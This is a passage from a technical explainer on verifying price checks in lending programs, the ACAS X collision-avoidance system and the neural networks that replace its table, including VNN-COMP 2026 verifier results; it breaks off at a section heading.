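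The solver has to work with the rounded arithmetic, but multiplying and dividing whole numbers makes formulas much harder to solve, so engineers often simplify the arithmetic. Certora proved many of its rules for Aave, including *R* ≥ *D* − *B*, on a version of the code that ignored rounding errors. If Balancer's code were simplified in the same way, 9 × 1.1 would be exactly 9.9 and the rule would pass.

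Still, there is good evidence that formal verification can find rounding faults. The Aave project found one that let a user withdraw a small amount without any deduction from their balance. In March 2025, Certora reported that formal verification had found another in a program called Kamino Lending. Checking the right rule against the real arithmetic would probably have exposed Balancer's fault before the thief found it. But no rule about Compound's code could have established what DAI was worth on 26 November 2020.

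### Checking a price before acting on it

That leaves checking the price as it arrives, most simply by taking the median of several sources. With Coinbase at $1.30 and Kraken and Bitfinex close to $1, the median is close to $1, whereas the mean is about $1.10. When OpenZeppelin audited a Compound feed that did use medians, it pointed out that at least half of the sources must be accurate and that a median lags behind a sudden real change, because it moves only once most of the sources have moved. The sources must also be independent, since five services that all copy Coinbase amount to one source. Compound later took its prices from Chainlink, a network that combines reports from many sources, and kept the comparison with Uniswap's average.

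Taking the median of several sources would not have prevented the errors at Aave or Moonwell, because their sources were correct. The errors were in the code that turned the sources' figures into a price.

A time average protects against brief errors. If DAI trades at $1 for 26 minutes of a half-hour and at $1.34 for the other four, the average is 1 + 0.34 × 4/30, or about $1.05. At that price, the loan in the earlier example would have a health factor of 1.08, so no bot could liquidate it.

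The same average lags behind a real fall in price. Suppose the $1,500 deposit is in ether, the debt is $1,000, and the price of ether falls steadily by 40% over half an hour and then stays there. The loan can be liquidated once the program values the deposit at less than $1,333.

| Minutes since the fall began | True value of the deposit | Value by the 30-minute average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | $1,500 |
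| 10 | $1,300 | $1,467 |
| 20 | $1,100 | $1,367 |
| 30 | $900 | $1,200 |
| 45 | $900 | $975 |
| 60 | $900 | $900 |

If the program used the current price, bots could liquidate the loan after about eight minutes, while the deposit was still worth far more than the debt. If it used the average, they would have to wait 22 minutes, and liquidating would then lose them money. A bot that repaid $500 would receive ether that the program valued at $540 but that was worth about $426. Liquidation would not be profitable until about minute 45, when the deposit would be worth $900 and the lenders would have lost at least $100. A longer average is harder to distort but makes the delay worse, because during a steady fall it lags the current price by half its length.

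Compound limited the current price to a band around the average, which was a reasonable compromise because the feed could follow a real fall faster than the average did, up to the edge of the band. But a 20% band also allows any error of up to 20%, and the loan in the example fails at 12.5%.

Limits on change work best when the designer knows how the quantity normally behaves. Almost any limit would have stopped Moonwell's price. Aave's 2.85% fall is harder to catch with a limit on the dollar price, because ether itself often moves that much in a day. But the ratio of wstETH to ether rises by less than 0.1% a week, and a 2.85% fall would undo about nine months of growth, so a limit on the ratio could be very strict.

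The designer must also decide what happens when a price fails the check. Pausing liquidations is safe if the price is wrong, but if the price is right, the lenders' losses grow during the pause. Members of Aave's forum suggested such a pause for sudden falls in the ratio. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must sometimes sit below the current ratio to reject an inflated one. This objection has some force against a check on every price, but much less against a check on updates to the cap. Chaos Labs said it would check before each update that the new cap is above the current ratio, with room for growth.

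Another option is to ignore the market. Compound fixed the price of USDC, a digital currency backed by dollar reserves, at $1. According to an earlier audit by OpenZeppelin (2020), Compound considered this less risky than trusting somebody else's price feed. A fixed price cannot spike, but it also stays at $1 when USDC loses value. With 75% of a deposit counting as security, a user could borrow $750 against 1,000 USDC. If USDC then dropped to 70 cents, the deposit would be worth $700, less than the loan, but the program would still value it at $1,000. USDC briefly fell below 90 cents in March 2023.

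Programs can also rely less on the feed. Qin and colleagues describe how MakerDAO, the program that issues DAI, auctioned deposits over several hours. The feed's price still determined whether a deposit was sold, but bidders chose how much of it to accept in return for their payment. In the earlier example, competition between bidders could have saved the borrower most of the $243 lost to the false price. But auctions need bidders, and Qin and colleagues note that even professional bots failed to keep up when heavy traffic congested the blockchain.

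Finally, a program can hold each new value before using it. For a market price, an hour's delay has much the same drawback as a slow average. For Aave's cap, it would do almost no harm, because the ratio hardly changes in an hour. But a delay only helps if a person or a program checks the value in that time. LlamaRisk noticed the error in March 2026 within minutes because it saw unusual liquidations. An hour's delay would have postponed both the liquidations and the warning, unless a person or a program had compared the pending cap with the current ratio.

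## How simulation and proof were used on aircraft collision avoidance

A collision-avoidance computer on an airliner has less than a minute to act, whereas a lending program could hold a new price for an hour before using it. The computer uses radio messages from the other aircraft to tell the pilots to climb or descend, usually 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. Regulators worldwide require such a system, called TCAS, on all large passenger and cargo aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) led the development of a successor, ACAS X, which US and European regulators had permitted by January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*. Engineers ran ACAS X through tens of millions of simulated encounters. A separate team proved under what conditions its advice is safe and compared those conditions with the table of scores that the program uses in flight.

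### What the aircraft tell each other

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how the system's computer updates its estimate of the other aircraft's position and motion once a second. To do this, it can send a radio query, which the other aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The delay before the answer gives the distance, and the answer contains the altitude. The computer then looks up the situation in a table and picks the best advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute", "do not descend" or no advice at all.

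If both aircraft carry the system, they must also avoid choosing the same direction. When one aircraft's computer advises its pilots to climb, it sends the other aircraft a coordination message telling it not to climb. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number must reverse its advice. The coordination message is a transactional input because it restricts what the other computer may advise.

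Who carries out the advice depends on the version. Pilots normally do so on airliners, which use ACAS Xa. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) defines a collision-avoidance system as one that advises the pilot. On some Airbus aircraft, however, the autopilot can fly TCAS's advice itself. ACAS Xr is for helicopters. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) also covers Xu and sXu, the versions for larger and smaller uncrewed aircraft. These can respond automatically or leave the response to a remote pilot, as in a system that Reliable Robotics has flight-tested for the FAA, according to AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*.

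Even when a pilot responds to a collision avoidance system, they have little time to judge whether its advice is right, and ignoring it can be fatal. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, one crew received an advisory from the system, TCAS, to climb, and another crew received one to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

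### A table computed backwards

TCAS chooses its advice using a large collection of hand-written rules. For ACAS X, engineers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the two aircraft, the advice available in each state, the probability of each next state and the penalty for each outcome. The probabilities depend only on the current state and the advice. A near-collision carries a very high penalty. Giving advice carries a low penalty to discourage needless alerts, and reversing or strengthening earlier advice is also penalized.

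Dynamic programming then finds the advice with the lowest expected penalty for every state by working backwards from the moment the aircraft would meet. In a toy version, height is divided into blocks, and the aircraft collide if they are in the same block at that moment. The penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for each step of advice. Without advice, our aircraft stays in its block 50% of the time, drifts up one block 25% of the time, and drifts down one block 25% of the time. If the program advises a climb, the aircraft rises one block 80% of the time, two blocks 10% of the time, and not at all 10% of the time.

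| Blocks above the other aircraft | One step before: no advice | One step before: climb | Two steps before: no advice | Two steps before: climb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 101 | 51 | 11.9 |
| 1 | 250 | 1 | 25.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

One block above and one step before, giving no advice carries an average penalty of 0.25 × 1,000 = 250, and a climb carries a penalty of 1, so the table should advise a climb. The lower figure becomes the penalty for that state when the calculation moves back another step. Two blocks above and two steps before, giving no advice has the lower penalty, because there is only a one-in-four chance of drifting to where advice is needed, and there would still be time to give it.

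Kochenderfer and colleagues needed as many as 10 million states. The calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, and it accounts for every possible path without listing each one. The table in a later version covers 648 billion combinations of distance, speed, direction and earlier advice. Researchers have tried to compress such tables into neural networks.

### Optimal only for the model

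The table gives the best advice for the probabilities and penalties that the engineers supplied. Suppose they had assumed that an aircraft without advice always stays in its block. With the aircraft one block above the other and one step before they pass, giving no advice would then carry no penalty and advising a climb would still carry a penalty of 1, so the table would give no advice. If real aircraft drifted as in the first model, a quarter of these encounters would end in a collision, even though the calculation was correct.

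The model of the pilot matters in the same way. In a simplified table that Kochenderfer and colleagues use as an illustration, pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond. The table therefore gives no advice in the last 5 seconds before a collision, even though a pilot who responded faster might still avoid it. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that safety can suffer when pilots depart from such a fixed response. The real ACAS X model assigns probabilities to a wide range of delays.

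An early version also did badly when aircraft approached parallel runways side by side. These aircraft were seldom in danger despite being close together, but the system issued 38% more advisories than TCAS because the engineers had not included such approaches in the model. The ACAS X family now includes a version, Xo, for such operations.

### Millions of simulated encounters

Engineers tested the table by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued alerts. Near-collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, are too rare in these recordings to estimate their rate reliably. The engineers therefore also generated new encounters with a statistical model they built from US radar data.

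Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give results from FAA studies of a later version. The rates are near-collisions per 10,000 encounters:

| Simulated encounters | Rate with TCAS | Rate with ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,173,906 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 5,956,128 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

These rates are far higher than on ordinary flights because the simulations start with aircraft that are about to pass close to each other. They therefore produce enough near-collisions to measure a rate, whereas NATS's 15 million successful flight plans gave only an upper bound on the failure rate. If every encounter counts equally, the largest set of simulations contains about 27,000 near-collisions with ACAS X, so chance would change the measured rate by only about 1%.

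The choice of encounters matters much more, since the reduction in collision risk ranges from 17% to 54% across the three sets. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, puts the reduction at about 20%. ACAS X also halved alerts in another set of 293,101 encounters, so its lower collision risk did not come from warning pilots more often.

### Searching for the likeliest near-collision

Random simulation measures how often near-collisions happen but spends most of its time on encounters that end safely. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed, searches for the near-collisions directly. Normally the simulator draws the pilots' turns and climbs at random. In their method, a search algorithm controls the draws and receives a reward according to what happens:

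- It gets a large reward if the encounter ends in a near-collision.
- Otherwise it pays a penalty equal to the smallest distance between the aircraft, so a closer miss scores better.
- At each step it also receives the logarithm of the probability of the movements it chose.

Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. The algorithm therefore ranks a near-collision that ordinary flying might produce above one that requires bizarre manoeuvres. It tries promising sequences more often but keeps exploring others. It needs no access to ACAS X's internal workings.

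In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near-collisions. The search steered the aircraft towards failure, so this figure is not an estimate of how often ACAS X fails. In several cases, one pilot was told to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. In others, a pilot first manoeuvred against the advice. Random sampling with the same computing time found no near-collisions.

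Lee and colleagues also ran a differential search for encounters that ended in a near-collision with one system but not the other. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. Some of the 28 occurred because ACAS X tends to wait longer before alerting, which reduces the number of alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

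The most interesting failure for machine-to-machine decisions involved three aircraft. The search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 such encounters, and in some of these the coordination messages conflicted. For each pair of aircraft, the messages determine which one goes above the other. Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible outcomes. In six of them, one aircraft goes to the top, another goes to the bottom, and the third is instructed not to climb or descend, so it stays level while the others pass above and below it. In the other two, the instructions form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible to satisfy. All three aircraft then receive conflicting messages, and none moves out of the way.

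Each message is well formed, genuine and current, and is a sensible instruction for the two aircraft that exchanged it. Tests with only two aircraft could never have revealed the problem, however many encounters they covered. The ACAS X developers already knew of it, and they and the TCAS team were working on it. Lee and colleagues consider it very rare.

When the search finds no near-collision, the algorithm may have missed one. In the simulator, pilots always complied after a fixed delay and sensors had no noise, so the search could not find failures that begin with a false position.

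### Proving when advice is safe

Proof can cover every path from a given position, including those that no search has tried. The table is too large for proof to be applied to it directly, so *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) identifies the positions and speeds for which each kind of advice would prevent a near-collision, whatever table it came from. These form the advice's safe region.

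The model is a hybrid system, which combines the separate steps of a program with continuous motion. Let *r* be the horizontal distance between the aircraft, *c* the speed at which they approach, *h* the height of the other aircraft above ours, and *v* our vertical speed relative to it. *r* falls at rate *c*, *h* falls at rate *v*, and *v* changes at whatever acceleration the pilot chooses, provided it complies with the advice. The program can issue new advice repeatedly, but only advice whose safe region contains the current state.

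According to the theorem, aircraft that start in the safe region never have a near-collision. The proof is by induction, as with the trading firm's exposure limit. Complying with safe advice keeps the aircraft inside its safe region, and any new advice must pass the same test. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof.

In one example, two aircraft are flying level and straight at each other, 16,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. The program advises our pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The distance will shrink to 500 feet in 20 seconds, and by then our aircraft must be more than 100 feet above the other.

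The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, which is about 8 feet per second squared. Climbing at 25 feet per second for the full 20 seconds would gain 500 feet, but building up to that speed loses 25²/(2 × 8), or about 39 feet. Our aircraft therefore gains at least 461 feet, and the advice is safe if the other aircraft is less than 361 feet above it. For aircraft that start level and far enough apart, the general condition is

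*h* < *V*(*r* − 500)/*c* − *V*²/(2*a*) − 100

where *V* is the advised rate of climb and *a* is the acceleration. The safe region for a climb extends downwards from this limit. Nothing above it is safe, because the pilot may climb faster than advised and meet an aircraft overhead.

A slower response shrinks the region:

| What the pilot does first | Height gained in 20 seconds | The other aircraft must be less than |
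|---|---|---|
| Responds at once | 461 feet | 361 feet above |
| Flies level for 3 seconds | 386 feet | 286 feet above |
| Accelerates downwards at a third of gravity for 3 seconds | 174 feet | 74 feet above |

If another aircraft is 300 feet above, the same advice is safe only in the first case. The proof for delayed responses must cover the worst permitted behaviour, so for a 3-second delay the limit comes from the last row.

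### Comparing the proof with the real table

The safe region turns a question about infinitely many future paths into simple arithmetic on the current state. Jeannin and colleagues first wrote the region as a statement about all future times, which made the proof easier. They then wrote it as formulas like the one above, which a computer can check quickly, and proved the two versions equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the ACAS X theorem to show how a safety proof can carry over when engineers replace one such formula with another.

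The researchers then checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 combinations. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that this kind of comparison took about eight days on ten 48-core computers. In the 2015 results, with a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 97.7% of the combinations were either safe or had no available advice that would have passed the check. For the other 2.3%, about 15 billion, the table's advice failed but different advice would have passed.

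These percentages don't measure collision risk, because the table lists dangerous positions more densely than harmless ones and includes many that aircraft hardly ever reach. They also depend on which combinations are counted. The 2016 paper found a similar number of counterexamples but checked only the 196 billion combinations in which no earlier advice was in force, so its share was about 8%.

In one counterexample, the advice creates the danger. Our aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and another, 1,200 feet above and 4,000 feet away horizontally, is descending at the same rate. The horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, our aircraft will by then be about 1,000 feet above the other. But the table advises "do not climb". Our aircraft levels off after gaining about 156 feet, the other descends to 89 feet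 above our starting height, and they pass 67 feet apart.

The researchers traced this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers began to improve. The 2016 paper adds that the ACAS X team had independently found a very similar case by simulation. That is reassuring about the simulations, but it also means that the discovery can't be credited to the proof alone.

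Many of the other counterexamples were false alarms. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it if necessary, but the first proof required each piece of advice to remain safe forever. After hearing this from the developers, the researchers defined "safeable" advice, which is either safe or can still be made safe by later advice. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one remaining case, the table's advice to a descending aircraft was to keep descending, but no stronger descent could have avoided the nearby aircraft, and a climb would have.

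Even checking every entry does not cover every flight, because the computer interpolates between entries. Suppose the scores for climbing, levelling off and descending are 10, 6 and 0 at one entry and 0, 6 and 10 at the next. Halfway between, they are 5, 6 and 5, so the computer will advise levelling off, although neither entry recommends it. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for coordination messages and for the ground. One remedy Jeannin and colleagues suggest is to test the final advice against the safe region during flight and replace it if it fails.

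### What the proof assumes

The theorem also depends on conditions that the computer cannot guarantee in flight:

- **The other aircraft** flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision-avoidance system of its own. In the example, an aircraft 250 feet above is well inside the safe region for an immediate response. If it then climbs at 500 feet per minute, it gains 167 feet in 20 seconds and passes only 44 feet below ours.
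- **Our pilot** does not turn, starts to comply within a stated delay and then follows the advice with at least the stated acceleration. The standard figures are 5 seconds for the first advice and 3 seconds when the program strengthens it.
- **The sensors** give the exact positions and speeds of both aircraft. If the other aircraft is 400 feet above ours but the computer registers 300, an immediate climb appears safe and ends with the aircraft 61 feet apart.

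Researchers have since relaxed the first assumption. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft can change course, and proves conditions under which our pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The sensor assumption is harder to remove. Real altitude reports, for example, come in steps of 25 feet. An engineer can allow for a known maximum error by shrinking the safe region, but this does not help when the reported aircraft does not exist.

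### The false alerts near Washington in March 2025

In early March 2025, crews near Reagan National Airport in Washington received collision warnings about aircraft that were not there. Two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) described the events in a letter based partly on an FAA briefing. TCAS issued ten false advisories to airline and U.S. Coast Guard aircraft, and three aircraft broke off their landings. The FAA traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had operated nearby without notifying the FAA and outside the conditions the two agencies had agreed on.

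Senator Ted Cruz blamed both the Secret Service and the Navy for the alerts on 1 March, and the acting head of the FAA confirmed his account at a hearing, FlightGlobal reported. The Secret Service denied involvement, according to Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*.

The alerts came from TCAS, not ACAS X, but the ACAS Xa version that Lee and colleagues tested takes the same inputs, so the episode is a fair test of the assumptions. The assumption of accurate sensing failed. The assumptions about straight flight and pilot delay made no difference, because there was no other aircraft to avoid. The false alerts did not violate the property that Jeannin and colleagues proved, which rules out near-collisions but not needless advice. The Markov decision process penalizes needless advice, but it accounts only for the sensor errors that the engineers modeled.

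A needless manoeuvre close to a busy airport can bring an aircraft nearer to real traffic, and repeated false alerts may lead pilots to distrust true ones. A crew can look out of the window and talk to the controller, but an uncrewed aircraft that responds automatically might start to climb or descend before anyone can question the advice.

Withholding advice can make false alerts rarer, but it can also leave pilots without advice before a real collision. A month earlier, an airliner and an Army helicopter had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people. FlightGlobal reports that Neal Suchy, who manages the FAA's TCAS programme, told investigators that neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa would have advised a climb or descent there, because both withhold such advice at low altitude. In a simulation, a prototype of ACAS Xr on the helicopter would have warned its crew of nearby traffic 73 seconds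 before the collision.

Comparing several sensors is more promising. ACAS X can use satellite-based position broadcasts, radar and cameras as well as transponder replies, so a designer could require a second source to confirm an aircraft before the computer advises a manoeuvre. But some real aircraft will show up on only one sensor, and this rule would delay or suppress the warning for them.

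## What can be proved about neural networks that replace the collision-avoidance table

ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for larger uncrewed aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Computers certified for aircraft may not have room for a table that size, so engineers built a prototype in which neural networks approximated the table and took up less than 3 megabytes. A neural network is a long formula with coefficients, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the outputs match a set of examples.

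Jeannin and colleagues could check an ACAS X table entry by entry, but a network has no entries. It calculates its advice for each combination of positions and speeds, and an engineer can't tell what that advice will be by reading the weights. The developers' earlier tests had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network could still give bad advice in a situation between two tested ones.

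### Forty-five networks and ten properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the prototype. Its advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until the two lose safe vertical separation, and the previous advice. To make lookups faster, the engineers chose set values for the last two and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities, scores five options, and advises the one with the lowest score. The options are: no conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

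Each network has 300 units in six layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights and adds the results to get a number *z*. It then outputs ReLU(*z*), which is *z* if *z* is positive and zero otherwise.

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, an SMT solver like the one Certora used on Aave's lending program, but able to reason about this function directly. They had it search for inputs that would break a stated property. These are some of their results:

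| Property | Networks tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the network never reports "no conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "no conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "no conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
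| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "no conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |

Not all of the 35 counterexamples led to repairs. The networks had a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft was far away, but people later judged this acceptable. In their view, the specification was wrong. The solver could show only that the networks did not match it.

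The proofs were slow. The 41 proofs of the property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing in total.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A much smaller network shows where the time goes. It has two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*)

Suppose the specification is that *y* never exceeds 1. This holds because *y* is the absolute difference between *a* and *b*.

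The quickest check is to calculate the range of each part. Since *a* − *b* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*) both lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges gives *y* at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require *a* to be 1 and 0 at the same time.

Splitting the problem on the sign of *a* − *b* removes this impossible combination:

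- If *a* ≥ *b*, the second unit gives zero, so *y* = *a* − *b*, which is at most 1.
- If *a* < *b*, the first unit gives zero, so *y* = *b* − *a*, which is at most 1.

Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1. Two lines of arithmetic have covered infinitely many inputs.

Most modern verifiers try something cleverer before they split. In linear bound propagation, they bound each unit by a straight line instead of a single number. When *z* lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is never above (*z* + 1)/2, the line that joins its values at the two ends. Therefore

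*y* ≤ (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 + (*b* − *a* + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, which proves the specification without a split, but this does not always work. If the network also adds *a* and *b* to its output, the result is twice the larger input, so it never exceeds 2. The lines give an upper bound of 1 + *a* + *b*, which can reach 3. After a split, the output is 2*a* in one case and 2*b* in the other, and both are at most 2.

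Branch and bound combines the two methods. The verifier calculates bounds for the whole input range and stops if they prove the specification. Otherwise it picks a unit whose sign is still undecided, splits the problem in two and calculates tighter bounds for each half. It keeps splitting the parts it hasn't proved until it has proved them all, finds a counterexample or runs out of time. It can also split the range of an input, which works well when there are only a few inputs, as in ACAS Xu.

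### What NP-completeness implies

Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so ten can produce 1,024 cases. Three hundred can produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to work through.

In practice, the bounds usually show whether the inputs to many of the units are positive or negative, so those units don't need a split. For example, if *a* is between 0.6 and 1 and *b* is between 0 and 0.4, *a* − *b* is always positive, and neither unit in the small network needs a split. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds were often enough to determine the rest.

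They also proved that the problem is NP-complete. A claimed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. But unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can settle every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify, and large networks can be easier than small ones.

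Rice's theorem does not rule out proving these properties in principle, because it applies to programs in general, whereas a ReLU network has no loops and consists only of additions, fixed multiplications and choices between two cases. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) shows how to translate such a network and its specification into a formula of linear arithmetic. Given enough time, an algorithm can always decide whether that formula is true. However, even some basic questions are undecidable for recurrent networks, which can process sequences of any length.

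### What verifiers can do in 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main part of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. Each problem had a time limit, and a tool could earn up to 100 points per set.

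| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |

The wrong answers include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but didn't supply a valid one. The two leading tools use bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck came second and had no wrong answers. Two people at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

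The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. Three tools solved all 186 problems based on them, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 problems and found a counterexample in the other 47. The solved problems include the properties on which Reluplex had run out of time.

Size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
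|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Vision transformers, which classify small photographs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 36 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

In the VGGNet16 problems, the verifier must determine whether small changes to an image, in some cases to a single pixel, can change the network's answer. If the changes are small enough, most units keep the same sign, so the verifier needs few splits despite the network's size. The vision transformers are much smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. For the traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

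α,β-CROWN failed to solve 209 problems altogether. Of these, 22 came from a set of 60 that its designer had chosen partly because the tool had already failed on some of them with much more time.

### When a verifier is wrong

A verifier that reports a false property as proved is worse than one that gives no answer, because engineers may rely on the result. The competition therefore awards 10 points for a right answer and none for no answer, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. With this scoring, guessing raises a verifier's score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right.

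Verification tools can give wrong answers even on small networks. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers on sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Another tool, Agate, gave 955 wrong answers, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it reported.

The organisers can recognise a false proof only if somebody finds a valid counterexample, which is a serious weakness. The tool ACT reported proving all 200 vision transformer properties, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN could not settle, and got full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. ACT may have been right every time, but a program that answered "proved" every time without checking would have scored the same. The designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, and they acknowledge that the set may therefore fail to reveal unsound tools. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere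 in the competition.

One remedy is to test the tools on problems with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss, as in SoundnessBench, a set of 60 problems. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, α,β-CROWN gave one, which was its only wrong answer, and Vibecheck gave none. A better remedy would be for each tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematical proofs. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal.

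### Rounding errors

Even a verifier with no bugs can be wrong about a network's behaviour on a real computer, because computers round. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, since it rounds 100.4 down both times, but it calculates 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Real computers keep many more digits, but a network performs many additions, and two machines may perform them in different orders.

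Rounding can also affect the verifier's own calculations. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every few thousand steps and restored its equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness.

Earlier VNN-COMP rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, which led to contradictions. In the small network above, *y* never exceeds 1 when the inputs are between 0 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit *a* = 1.0001 and *b* = 0 as a counterexample, which gives *y* = 1.0001. The judges could then have accepted both this counterexample and another tool's proof that *y* never exceeds 1.

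Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated range. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software, then check the output:

- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reported a proof.

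Two tools can therefore still earn full points for opposite answers. However, a doubtful counterexample no longer makes a correct proof look wrong. Ladner and colleagues point out that the problem remains for inputs very close to a boundary, because the standard software also rounds numbers.

This is a reasonable compromise for a competition, but it isn't enough for an aircraft. The engineers could prove a slightly stronger property, for example that the best option beats every other by more than the largest rounding error the flight computer could make. The result would then hold however the computer rounded.

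### Sensible turns that end in a collision

Each of these proofs covers only one calculation at a time. Katz and colleagues proved that the networks never output "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. A network that alternated between advising left and right turns every second would also satisfy this property, but the aircraft would keep flying roughly straight ahead.

Ruling out collisions requires analysing the network together with the motion of both aircraft (the closed loop), because each piece of advice changes the aircraft's course, and so the network's next input and advice. Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an immediate response to the advice, and another aircraft that only flies straight, all of which favour the system.

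Their method rounds positions and speeds to a grid, so they need to run the networks at only a finite number of points. It starts from collisions and works backwards, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' advice would lead to a collision. When this search reached positions where the aircraft were still well apart, they made the grid finer. Eventually they replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and some still ended in a collision.

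In one encounter, traced second by second, the other aircraft approaches from behind. With 16 seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, they are about 4,200 feet apart and the advice is a weak right turn. The advice stays the same while the gap closes by more than 200 feet a second. With seven seconds left it becomes a strong right turn, but by then the aircraft are only about 2,300 feet apart. Each turn seems reasonable on its own, so a check of individual outputs would probably not have flagged any of them.

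### Joining a proof about the network to a proof about motion

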